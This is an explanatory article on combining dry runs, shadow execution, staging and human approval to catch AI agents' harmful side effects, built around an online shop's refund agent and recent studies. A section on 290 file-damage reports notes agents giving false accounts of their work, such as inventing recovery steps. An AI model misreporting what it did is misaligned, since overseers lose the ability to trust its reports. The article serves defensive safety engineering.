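# Dry runs, shadow execution, staging and human approval as combined safeguards for AI agents

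## The four safeguards and the side effects they are meant to catch

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database or an email account. People use agents to write software, answer customers, manage files and place orders. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent changes things outside the conversation, and some of those changes are hard or impossible to undo. Engineers can put four main safeguards between an agent's decision and its effect. They can preview the action, run the agent on live inputs without letting it act, try the action on a copy, or hold the action until a person allows it.

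The language model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives the details, such as an order number and the amount of a refund. A separate program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) calls this program the harness and notes that one session can go through hundreds of such rounds. The harness is the natural place for a safeguard because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt but cannot complete a call that the harness blocks.

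An online shop's customer-service agent might have three tools, which edit customer records in the shop's database, issue refunds through a payment company, and send email. A customer writes that her lamp arrived broken. The agent finds the order, marks it as damaged, refunds $40 and emails an apology. The last three actions have side effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own reasoning, whether intended or not. They can also go wrong through ordinary mistakes, such as marking the wrong order, emailing the wrong person or issuing the correct refund twice.

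The shop can drop a mistaken action before its commit point, but afterwards it has to repair, compensate or apologise, so all four safeguards act before that point. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places the commit point at the moment when an effect becomes durable or visible to outsiders and can no longer be rolled back automatically. An apology email in the drafts folder can still be dropped, but it passes the commit point once the mail server sends it on.

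### Two questions that separate the safeguards

The four safeguards and the staged commit, a close relative of staging, can be classified by whether the action runs and whether it touches the real system.

| Safeguard | Does the action run? | Does it touch the real system? | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | No | No, beyond reading it | The refund tool shows "$40 on order 5678" and stops |
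| Shadow execution | No | No, beyond reading live inputs | Staff answer customers while a log collects what the agent would have done |
| Staging environment | Yes | No, only a separate copy | The agent refunds a made-up order through a test account |
| Staged commit | Yes, in a private layer over the real system | Only if someone accepts the result | An edited record stays invisible to other staff until a manager accepts it |
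| Human approval | Yes, once a person allows it | Yes | A member of staff presses "approve" and the money moves |

A dry run and shadow execution get the same two answers but test different things. A dry run previews one action, usually just before somebody decides whether to go ahead with it. Shadow execution collects many decisions over days or weeks so the shop can judge the agent itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement for automatic controllers, where the new policy logs what it would have done while the existing controller keeps acting. In the shop, the human staff take the place of the existing controller.

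Human approval also differs from the other safeguards in that it provides no new information about the action. The person decides based on what the screen shows, so the approval is only as good as the preview, and is worth little if the screen shows a command they can't read. Approval is a safeguard because the rule requiring it sits outside the model. Cloudflare, which sells tools for building agents, lets developers attach the approval requirement to the tool itself. The agent then either waits for an answer or suspends the task and resumes it after someone has answered.

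### The same words for different things

Vendors use these terms loosely, and a few almost reverse them. In GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the AI part of a workflow runs in full, but the system skips every write and prints a preview of the issue, comment or code change instead. Despite the name, this is a dry run, since there is no copy for the action to run on. GitHub's "shadow evaluation" is a form of staging, because it makes real writes to a safe target outside production, such as a temporary repository. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* includes both as steps towards live writes and warns against substituting one for the other, since the preview is for judging the workflow's decisions and the safe target is for testing whether the system can write them correctly.

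AWS uses "shadow" in the more common sense. In its *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, a shadow test runs a new version of an agent on a copy of real traffic and never shows users its answers. Chen and colleagues use "shadow state" to describe a staged commit, in which an agent's file changes take effect in a private view before anyone accepts them.

"Preview" and "test" are riskier words, because some products use them to label features that can change live data. The Preview panel in Salesforce's *Explore the New Agent Builder* has two modes. Simulate runs no actions, while Live Test runs them and changes data in the customer's own Salesforce account. Gorgias makes customer-service software for online shops, and its *Perform real Actions in AI Agent's Test page* (2025) describes a switch that lets the agent cancel orders and process refunds in the shop's live systems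 during a test. The switch is off by default, and the company advises using test orders where possible. The test in Zapier's *Test and iterate on your workflow in the new builder* also runs each step with real data from the user's connected accounts, though the user can approve or reject actions along the way.

Even a true shadow mode may have side effects. The one described in Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* never sends the agent's replies to customers, but it adds each draft to the real ticket as a private note and raises two new kinds of event that can trigger the help desk's automation rules. If our shop had a rule that closed tickets or alerted a manager whenever one of those events occurred, the agent would set off those actions without ever replying to a customer. The shop therefore can't rely on the label "shadow mode" and has to ask the two questions about each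 product.

### Four measures for comparing them

Fidelity is how closely what a safeguard shows matches what would happen in the real system. The two modes in Salesforce's *Preview and Debug an Agent (Beta)* differ widely in fidelity. In simulated mode, a language model makes up the result of each action from the developer's description of it. In live mode, the actual code runs in a development account. The simulation can reveal that the agent calls the refund tool at the wrong moment, but not that the refund code mishandles amounts over $1,000, because that code never runs. Fidelity also declines as the real system changes and the copy or preview stays the same. This gap, called drift, grows until someone updates the copy or preview.

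Closing it accounts for a large part of maintenance cost, the second measure. The rest goes to a second database, test accounts with the payment company, and people to read the logs. AWS says the main expense of shadow tests is the infrastructure for running two versions in parallel.

Latency is the delay that a safeguard adds. It can affect each action, as when a customer waits for someone to approve her refund, or the whole project. Freshdesk suggests running the agent in shadow mode for a trial period, such as two weeks, before it goes live. This doesn't delay any customer, but it postpones whatever the shop hoped to gain. Per-action delay is the reason for treating actions differently. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting some actions run freely, reporting others to a person, and holding the rest for approval, depending on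 their impact and how reversible they are. According to the guidance, reviewing every action the same way either slows routine work severely or lets a serious decision through without proper review.

The last measure is which side effects the safeguard catches. It has two parts, the catch rate (the share of harmful actions stopped) and the number of false alarms (harmless actions stopped or delayed). Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, measured both by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs and counting where different rules would have paused for approval. A simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have paused 18 of the 29 attack actions they could identify. A stricter rule, which also treats web requests as suspicious once the agent has read data, would have paused all 29. It would also have paused 1,904 times across 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times a run,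 which is only nine more pauses in total than the simple rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the 100% catch rate depends on that modelling choice and on that set of attacks.

A single catch rate for all side effects would be misleading, because a safeguard may stop nearly every bad file edit but do nothing about two refunds that conflict. It helps to assess each kind of side effect separately.

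### Six classes of side effect

| Class | Kind of side effect | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local changes that someone can undo | The agent overwrites its own case notes, and the earlier version still exists |
| 2 | Changes to shared systems that take work to undo | It merges two customers' records, and staff add new orders before anyone notices |
| 3 | External effects that allow only compensation | It refunds the wrong order |
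| 4 | Effects that nobody can take back | It emails one customer's home address to another |
| 5 | Effects that appear only under real load, scale or concurrency | Two runs handle the same complaint at the same moment, and both pay |
| 6 | Harm from several steps, each harmless alone | It updates an email address on request, then sends a gift-card refund there; the request came from a thief |

Classes 1 to 4 rank side effects from easily repaired to irreparable, following an older scheme. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for, and those with no practical remedy. It traces this scheme to the saga pattern, a technique for long database transactions that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. Classes 5 and 6 depend on whether anyone could have noticed the harm in advance, so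 a side effect can belong to a class on each scale. For example, a double refund from colliding runs belongs to class 5 because of how it arises and to class 3 because of what it takes to put right.

Class 1 is narrower than it looks because Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent restoring it already has the power to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

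A colleague's later work often pushes a change into class 2. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, including cases where another writer had since changed the same file. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work. A merge that compared all the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In their database test, deleting a table that the agent had created could also erase a row that somebody else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would not have revealed the loss.

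With class 3, the earlier state cannot be restored because the effect has entered someone else's system. The shop can charge the customer again or ask for its money back, but her bank statement will show both transactions. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, lists the usual compensating steps (cancel, refund, release) and notes that audit records and whatever others have already observed remain. Where class 3 ends is open to dispute. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) groups irreversible transfers with leaks and physical damage as beyond credible recovery. A card refund to a known customer seems compensable, but a cryptocurrency payment to a stranger does not. Agent research has done little on reversing effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism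 of any sort in only 27 of 435 works.

Disclosure is the clearest case of class 4. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in their most severe class, even when the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it does not make the reader forget. Similarly, replacing a leaked password limits what a thief can do next but does not undo the disclosure.

Many of the available tools can take such actions, but agents seldom do. Of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 115 (21.5%) carry the most severe label. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some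 way. The study used Anthropic's own Claude model to judge each call from that call alone, without the rest of the session. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where most work stays in files, and our shop's agent would make a very different mix of calls.

Class 5 covers harm that a small, tidy trial never produces. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a helper agent fed automatic "yes" answers to a program until the output file reached 851 gigabytes and filled the disk. The first few answers looked harmless. Concurrency, where several processes work on the same thing at once, can also cause this kind of harm. In the shop, several runs can check the same order for an existing refund, find none, and each pay one. A test with one customer at a time will always pass. GitHub names concurrency and duplicate handling among the reasons to go beyond previews, and AWS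 recommends shadow tests because some behaviour appears only with real data and traffic.

For class 6, Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises the failures, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they carry secret material into a chat room. Chen and colleagues also explain why a cleverer check on each step would not solve the problem. Let *H* be the full history of a task and π(*H*) the part of it that a given check can observe. If *H* is harmful, another history *H′* is harmless, and π(*H*) = π(*H′*), the check cannot reliably tell them apart, so any rule it applies will either let the harm through or stop legitimate work. A filter that reads only the outgoing message has this problem when the summary has reworded the secret,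 and it would also need a record of where the summary came from.

Retries cause class 6 harm without any secret or attacker. Agents often write a block of code that makes several changes. If the third change fails, the first two have already happened, but the agent receives only an error message, rewrites the block and runs it again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied this in recorded runs on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. They replayed 200 randomly chosen failed blocks and confirmed from the database that 145 had left some changes behind. In 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, the agent's next steps did lasting harm. After weighting, the estimated rate is 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30 harmful cases, the agent repeated something already done, such as a purchase. In four it destroyed existing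 data, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

These rates do not carry over to today's strongest agents, because half the sample came from models released before 2025 and one small open model supplied 86 of the 100 newer cases. The mix of harms is more useful. A monitor searching for repeated calls would have found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harmful recoveries in the sample, because some harms, such as a first-time deletion, involve no repeated call.

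Sorting real tools into classes takes judgment, and people who try it disagree. When Sufi rated 150 of the registry's tools with AI help, 75 of the resulting 148 ratings matched the draft labels, 67 were more severe and six were milder. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might already have noticed a change and who could reverse it. Many tools also carry hints that they are read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. For 118 of 481 comparable tools, those hints led to a different class from the registry's. A shop will have to classify its refund tool based on its own backups, staff and payment contract.

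### What 290 reports of file damage contain

Zhong and colleagues did the first systematic study of how agents misuse files, as part of their work on a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 products, and Anthropic's Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61) have the most. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction. They developed their categories by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels themselves.

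Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and the remaining 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, excluding unknowns, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files, the user's other files or stored credentials. Users could recover easily in 31% of cases and with substantial effort in 29%. They permanently lost everything affected in 23% and part of it in 17%.

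In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 21% it recognised the damage and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing recovery steps. An agent's report that all went well is therefore poor evidence that it did, which weakens any safeguard that relies on such reports.

In one case, an agent copied a folder of legal documents and then deleted the originals. The files were placeholders for documents stored in Apple's iCloud, so the copies were empty and 110 documents were lost. In another, an agent's shell lost track of its working folder after the user interrupted it, and a command to clear a build folder ran in the main project folder. The commands looked ordinary in both cases, and the damage depended on the state of the machine. Filters that search commands for dangerous words can also miss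 deletions, because an agent can delete a file with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` or a Python script, and a rule against `rm` doesn't block the others. Zhong and colleagues count failures of the harness among the causes in 218 of the 290 reports, the model's mistakes in 168, and failures in the user's review in 105, with many reports in more than one group. In 80 of those 105, the actions had been approved automatically.

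These shares are not accident rates, because people post about a wiped drive but not about sessions that went fine, and nobody knows how many sessions lie behind the 290 reports. This selection matters most for the reassuring finding that users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known. The true share is probably lower, since harm that a user never notices rarely gets reported unless a security researcher finds it.

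The study also covers only files, where a backup can often reduce a disaster to a class 1 nuisance. Of our shop agent's three tools, only the one that edits records works on anything comparable. A mistaken refund starts in class 3 and a mistaken email in class 4, and the shop can't undo either by restoring an earlier version, as 31% of users did with their files.

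## Dry runs: previewing an action before it happens

A developer can build a dry run's preview into the tool or the harness, produce it with fixed checks, or ask a model to predict the outcome. These approaches differ a good deal in how much they draw on the real system, which largely determines how far to trust them.

### Tools with a preview mode

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, sets up servers, networks and other cloud infrastructure to match a configuration, a text file that describes what should exist. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the `plan` command reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the configuration, and proposes changes that would make the two match. Terraform doesn't make those changes until somebody runs `apply`. If a value doesn't exist yet, such as the address the cloud provider will assign to a new server, the plan prints "(known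 after apply)", as phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* explains.

The plan step reads the real system's state but doesn't send the provider any requests to create resources, so a plan that looks perfect can still fail on `apply`. For instance, the account may have reached its server limit, or the provider may have withdrawn the machine image named in the file. There seems to be no published study of how often this happens.

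In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), seven models wrote 510 configurations each. GPT-5.4 wrote the most that passed `validate`, Terraform's check of the file itself, but only 73.1% of those also produced a plan. CodeLlama 13B wrote the fewest that passed `validate`, but 124 of those 132 produced a plan, the highest share of any model. Of the 413 planning failures across all models, 346 occurred because the file declared a variable without giving it a value. Such a failure is easy to notice and does little harm, but it shows that passing one stage is weak evidence that a configuration will pass the next. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) counts validation, planning and policy failures separately for this reason.

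An operator can also make a Terraform plan less reliable by using the option `-refresh=false`, which saves time by not reading remote objects. HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. An agent that writes its own commands can add that option too, so the harness should run the plan itself with fixed options and show the reviewer that output rather than the agent's summary.

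Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, offers a server-side dry run. The client sends the real request with a dry-run marker. The server checks the sender's permissions, fills in default values, validates the result and applies the cluster's admission rules, then returns the finished object without storing it. Kubernetes doesn't start any programs during the dry run, so it doesn't catch a misspelt image name or a program that crashes on start-up.

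Ansible, which configures machines through a list of tasks, has a check mode in which each module (the code behind one kind of task) reports what it would have changed. What the report covers depends largely on each module's author, because a module without check-mode support does nothing and reports nothing. Ansible also normally skips tasks that run arbitrary shell commands. A report of no changes can therefore mean either that nothing would change or that Ansible did not check some of the tasks.

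A developer can preview a database update by opening a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all), running the update, reading the number of affected rows and a sample of the new values, and then rolling everything back. The preview is very accurate because the statement runs against the real data. That also makes it a borderline case, close to a staged commit except that nobody can accept the result afterwards. If the update triggers code that calls an outside service, the rollback can't undo that call, because it covers only the database. The changed rows also stay locked until the rollback, so previewing a large update can delay customers. In MySQL, a statement that alters a table's structure commits immediately, so a developer who tried to preview one this way couldn't roll it back.

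Previews matter most when an action cannot be reversed. *ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for agents that make blockchain transactions, requires a simulation before every transaction. The model that proposes a transaction has no access to the signing keys. Before requesting a signature, the system simulates the transaction, applies fixed rules to the result, and gives the user a readable report of what the transaction would do and cost. If the simulation shows an unsafe outcome, the model has to plan again.

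### Intercepting writes in the harness

Many tools have no preview mode. The shop's refund tool, for example, may take an order number and an amount and issue the refund immediately. The harness can still supply a preview because every call passes through it. The developer marks each tool as reading or writing, lets the reads through, and replaces each write with code that records the call and sends the agent some reply.

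GitHub's staged mode previews 23 built-in kinds of output, and a team can switch it on for one kind while the others run normally. The preview of a new issue shows the title, text, labels and assignees, which is nearly everything the action would change. When an action would start another workflow, the preview shows that workflow's name and inputs but not what it would do.

Developers who add their own kinds of output have to write the preview themselves. GitHub sets a variable during staged mode, and the custom code must check that variable and skip the real operation when it is set. GitHub's example does this for a Slack message. If a developer forgot the check, the message would presumably be sent during the preview. A cautious harness would block any tool that can write data or send messages but has no preview.

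When the harness suppresses an action, it is hard to choose what to tell the agent. Suppose it suppresses a refund and the agent's next step is to email the customer her refund number. If the harness returns an error, the agent may look for another way to pay. If it returns an invented number, the agent puts that number in the email, and every later preview builds on it. If it truthfully reports that it recorded the call and paid nothing, the agent may stop, and the reviewer never sees the email. Reads cause a similar problem. An agent that marks an order as damaged and then looks it up will find it unmarked, and may try again. Interception is therefore most reliable for the first write in a task and becomes less reliable with each later one.

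### Checks that follow fixed rules

A preview takes less effort if it only checks whether an action can work as written, without showing its effect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested this kind of preview on 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools. A fifth were working examples from a public collection. Althoubi deliberately broke the rest, dividing them equally among four errors: a nonexistent program, faulty syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option.

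The checker has the shell parse the command without running it, looks up whether the program exists, and compares each option with a list taken from the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in 2.55 milliseconds. All 198 false alarms came from real options that were missing from the help-text lists. When the checker stopped judging one ambiguous style of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and the catch rate did not drop, but none of the planted errors used that style, so the test could not have detected a drop.

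The 95.8% also depends on the equal mix of errors. The checker caught every missing program and every syntax error but only 91.6% of the false options, so the rate would be closer to 91.6% for an agent whose errors are mostly invented options. Valid commands are also far more common in real work than in this benchmark. If 50 commands in 1,000 were invalid, the checker would catch about 48 of them and, at its 7.0% false-alarm rate, wrongly flag about 67 of the 950 valid ones. Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact checks, and issuing a warning when an option looks doubtful.

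A file edit that succeeds in the wrong place is more dangerous than one that fails. Althoubi applied 640 edits to 224 Python files, changing the files slightly between reading and editing them. After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that identified a function by name changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never caused silent errors, provided the program rejected ambiguous matches. If the text had changed, the edit failed with an error and the agent could try again.

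Looser matching gives up some of this protection. When the program accepted approximately matching text, 2.3% of single edits silently landed in the wrong place, as did 39% of edits that changed several places at once. Althoubi's stricter version made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to disturbed files, against 98% for approximate matching. The same trade-off exists outside code. An instruction to refund the third order in the list can refund the wrong one if somebody adds an order, whereas "refund order 5678, lamp, $40" lets the harness check the details against the record.

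*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each action an agent proposes against the state of the machine. The program converts the action into a common form and reads any Python script the action would run. It then lists conditions that must hold, such as that a file exists or that a package contains a certain function, and tests each one by reading the workspace. If a condition is false, the program warns the agent and names the condition. If it cannot tell whether a condition is true, it lets the action through.

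The mistakes a dry run is meant to catch are common. In 4,398 recorded runs of one coding agent, Shan and colleagues confirmed that 9,595 calls, about 8% of the total, were based on a false assumption about the machine or the tools. When the agent recovered, it typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill model use).

On 2,508 hand-labelled actions, 94.0% of StateMirror's warnings were correct, and it caught 72.2% of the faulty calls in a median of 1.5 milliseconds. For the best of three language models given the same task, 69.4% of warnings were correct, and it caught 53.5% of the faulty calls and took nearly 18 seconds. Most of the faulty calls StateMirror missed involved conditions that it failed to extract from the code or command. Some of its false alarms concerned files that the action itself, or an earlier step, would have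 created. More than half of the benchmark's actions were faulty, which raises the share of correct warnings, but that share was similar in a live trial, where StateMirror issued 50 warnings in 3,829 actions and 46 were confirmed when the action failed.

In 79 tasks where StateMirror found a faulty call, blocking such calls cut the agent's time by 15.8% and its tokens by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks either way. The gain is mainly in efficiency, since most of the blocked calls would have failed with an error anyway. The safety benefit is probably largest when the faulty call is in the middle of a block of changes. Trofimov and Novikov found that failed blocks often leave earlier changes behind, and a check that notices a missing file before the block starts would prevent that.

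Neither checker tests whether the action is a good idea. Althoubi says that a valid command with a harmful effect will pass. A well-formed refund to the wrong customer also passes.

### Asking a model to predict the outcome

A language model can predict the result of almost any proposed action, even where the tool has no preview and no fixed rule applies, but its predictions are often wrong. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the history of an interaction and one final action, then compared the response each model predicted with what the real software returned. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 49.57% of 1,632 tasks, and the runner-up on 28.13%.

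The models averaged 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only the objects it named, and 5.1% when it also changed others. A reviewer most needs to hear about those unnamed objects, because the command doesn't mention them. But the 5.1% overstates the weakness, since nearly all the tasks in that group were long artificial audits, where the deciding facts appeared many turns earlier and one wrong value failed the whole answer. In a simpler failure, from a game in the benchmark, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that crafting an item would succeed, but the game rejected the attempt because earlier turns had used up the quota. A model previewing a refund could overlook a monthly limit in the same way.

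Predicting an action's result can be hard even without a long history. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave models the complete current state and the tool's own code, so they had nothing to remember. All seven models predicted the resulting state with at least 97% accuracy when nothing should change. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell to 22% when one or two values changed, 8.5% for three to six, and 4% for seven or more. A reasoning model with more lenient scoring would probably do better, because the tested models answered without extended reasoning and an exact match can require details, such as clock times, that the stored state does not contain.

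Agents that predict the results of their own actions tend to be optimistic. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested three small open models in a text-based household game. When an action was impossible, the smallest model predicted success 86% of the time, and the two larger ones 25% and 27%. Showing the models the true outcome of each option raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while showing them their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. Over whole games the predictions helped, apparently because they reminded the agent of what it had already seen. For one model, notes that only repeated earlier observations gave two thirds of the benefit. An agent's own forecast is thus a poor substitute for a preview, since it mostly repeats the beliefs behind the proposed action.

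In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting the outcomes of actions makes agents behave more safely. On digital office tasks, a gate that blocked actions with bad predicted outcomes raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of the four completed less of their work, and average token use rose 6.3-fold. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for only one model. When the agent could consult the prediction but was free to ignore it, two of the four models' safety scores on the office tasks fell.

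The gains may owe little to the content of the predictions. For one model, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. Much of the gain seems to have come from stopping the agent and making it try again. Zhao and colleagues also found a case where the agent treated a "zero risk" prediction as clearance and made no further checks. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?*, a 2026 survey of such predictors, warns that a confidently wrong predictor can be worse than none. Predictions are better used to prompt further checks than to approve actions.

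### The preview that was true an hour ago

A preview can be perfectly accurate and still mislead because the system changes before the action runs. Suppose the shop's agent wants to cancel unpaid orders, and proposes this at 10:00:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE payment = 'pending'`

A dry run of an update that cancels all pending orders finds 40 of them. A manager checks the list, sees that they are abandoned baskets, and plans to approve the update after a meeting. At 10:30 a colleague imports 3,960 paid orders from the shop's second website, and the import marks each one "pending" until the accounts have been matched. When the manager approves the update at 11:00, it cancels 4,000 orders, 99% of which nobody has reviewed. If each cancellation also sends an email, restoring the database from a backup will not recall the emails.

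A short expiry time would reduce the risk, but an import five minutes after the preview would cause the same damage. A better guard runs the update inside a transaction, reads the number of rows it changed, and rolls back unless that number is 40. The count has to come from the update itself, because under many databases' default settings new rows can appear between a separate count and the update. The total can still match when the set of orders has changed, for example if ten customers have paid and ten new unpaid orders have arrived.

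The strongest form of dry run saves the 40 order numbers at 10:00, with a version number for each record. The later update changes only the saved records whose version numbers are still the same. If five customers have paid by 11:00, the update cancels the other 35 orders and reports the five it skipped. The manager's approval should apply to the saved list, not to the statement.

Terraform's preview can go out of date before the operator applies the changes. HashiCorp cautions that without a saved plan, other changes in the meantime may alter the final effect, so the operator should check the final plan again before applying it. If the operator saves the plan to a file, `apply` performs only the changes listed there, according to HashiCorp's introduction to the command line. HashiCorp's *modes and options* explains that Terraform's hosted service also discards a saved plan if another run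 first changes the state, which is Terraform's own record of the infrastructure. Changing a server by hand in the provider's control panel does not update that record, so the service may keep the outdated plan.

### Scripts, and previews that change things

When an agent proposes `python cleanup.py`, a simple preview shows only that command, not the code in the script and any files it loads. Showing the source code helps only a reviewer who can follow it, and the script may not determine which files to delete until it runs. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, points out that people who let a model write their commands are further from the logic and less likely to notice mistakes. If a script unexpectedly creates files in a distant folder, the user may not find them until much later. The harness can require the agent to make its changes through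 separate tools that it can preview, or run the script in a private layer and list what changed.

Some previews have side effects. A saved Terraform plan contains the full configuration, and HashiCorp warns that it stores sensitive values in readable form even when the terminal output hides them. Attaching that file to an approval request could leak a password. Terraform configurations can also include data sources that run a local program during planning, so planning a configuration written by an untrusted agent may execute the agent's code. In Ansible, an author can set a task to run for real even in check mode. Kubernetes rejects a dry run if the request would reach an external admission service that isn't declared free of side effects, but it doesn't verify the declaration. Preview commands therefore need restricted credentials too, preferably read-only ones.

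### Which side effects a dry run catches, and the upkeep

The studies above measure invalid commands and wrong predictions, but none reports how often each class of harmful action is caught. The assessment below is therefore based on what a good preview shows, and it assumes that a person or a rule checks the preview.

| Class | What a dry run can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local, reversible | The wrong file or field | Changes made inside a script |
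| 2. Shared, hard to undo | Too many records, or the wrong ones | Changes by colleagues after the preview |
| 3. Compensation only | A wrong order number or amount | A correct-looking refund that the shop has already paid |
| 4. Irreversible | A wrong recipient, or an address in the email text | A secret that the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| 5. Load and concurrency | An unexpectedly large row count | Two runs that each preview the same refund |
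| 6. Several harmless steps | Harm visible in a preview of the whole sequence | Steps that the reviewer sees one at a time |

Dry runs are most useful in classes 1 and 2, where a tool can compare the state before and after the action. In classes 3 and 4 they catch mistakes in the details of the call, which is still valuable because those mistakes can't be fully repaired later. They help little in classes 5 and 6.

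The upkeep depends on who maintains the preview. HashiCorp maintains Terraform's, so the user mainly has to wait while the program reads the remote objects. Fixed checks need almost no resources to run, but someone must update Althoubi's option lists whenever a tool changes version, and StateMirror's 5,800 lines would need new parts for each programming language beyond Python. Intercepted writes can need the most attention, because the preview and the real operation are separate pieces of code. If a developer changes the refund tool so that it also returns the postage, the preview will still show $40 when the customer receives $46.

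The shop can detect mismatches by storing each preview, reading the result after the real action, and logging any difference. This takes one extra read per action and someone to investigate the differences. The shop would still find the postage error only after the first wrong refund had gone out. A developer who changes a tool should therefore also run the comparison on a test order before releasing the new version.

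## Shadow execution: running the agent on live inputs without letting it act

Before a shop lets an agent issue refunds, it needs to know how often the agent proposes bad ones. A dry run shows only one proposal at a time, but the shop can use shadow execution to estimate the rate by comparing the agent's decisions on live tickets with those of the staff.

### Setting up a shadow run

The shop copies each ticket to the agent as it arrives, along with the records the agent will look up. The copy has to be prompt because staff change those records as they work. If the agent reads order 5678 an hour late, it may find that a staff member has already refunded it, which reveals the answer. The shop can avoid this by running the agent immediately or by giving it a snapshot of the records from when the ticket arrived.

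As with a dry run, something outside the model has to block writes. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a self-driving research car with a mode that electronically disconnects the steering, brakes and accelerator while the sensors and computers keep running. The shop's nearest equivalent is to give the agent read-only credentials.

The harness stores each decision when the agent makes it, with the input, the records the agent read, and the version of the model and prompt. GitHub advises against reconstructing predictions from logs later. A reconstruction can easily include a newer prompt or a fact that nobody knew at the time.

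Staff should make their own decisions before they see the agent's. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), an agent gives reference answers on shipping documents while human auditors still review every case, so the auditors' decisions provide correct answers at no extra labelling cost. But if auditors read the agent's answer first, some may simply accept it, and the agreement rate will then overstate the agent's accuracy.

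### Scoring disagreements when the staff may be wrong

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and agents, lists first among the evidence to collect how often the agent agrees with human decisions. This rate is easy to compute, but it counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake.

Sometimes the agent and the human disagree because the human knows something the agent can't look up. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, split 2,760 replies by human support staff into 8,680 factual claims. They could fully verify only 74.8% of the claims from the agent's knowledge base and customer records. Many of the others may have been true, since about half of them concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete on the agent's side. Such a disagreement is a reason to improve the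 agent's tools, but only weak evidence about its judgment.

An agent that resembles the staff more closely can still perform worse. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent to follow the staff's answer templates, and it followed them more closely than another version in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. They then tested both versions in a nine-day randomised trial on live customers, about 3,800 for each version. The template-following version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4% for the other. A closed conversation may still leave the customer's problem unsolved, but expert reviewers also found more critical errors in the template-following version's conversations (2.8% compared with 0.9%).

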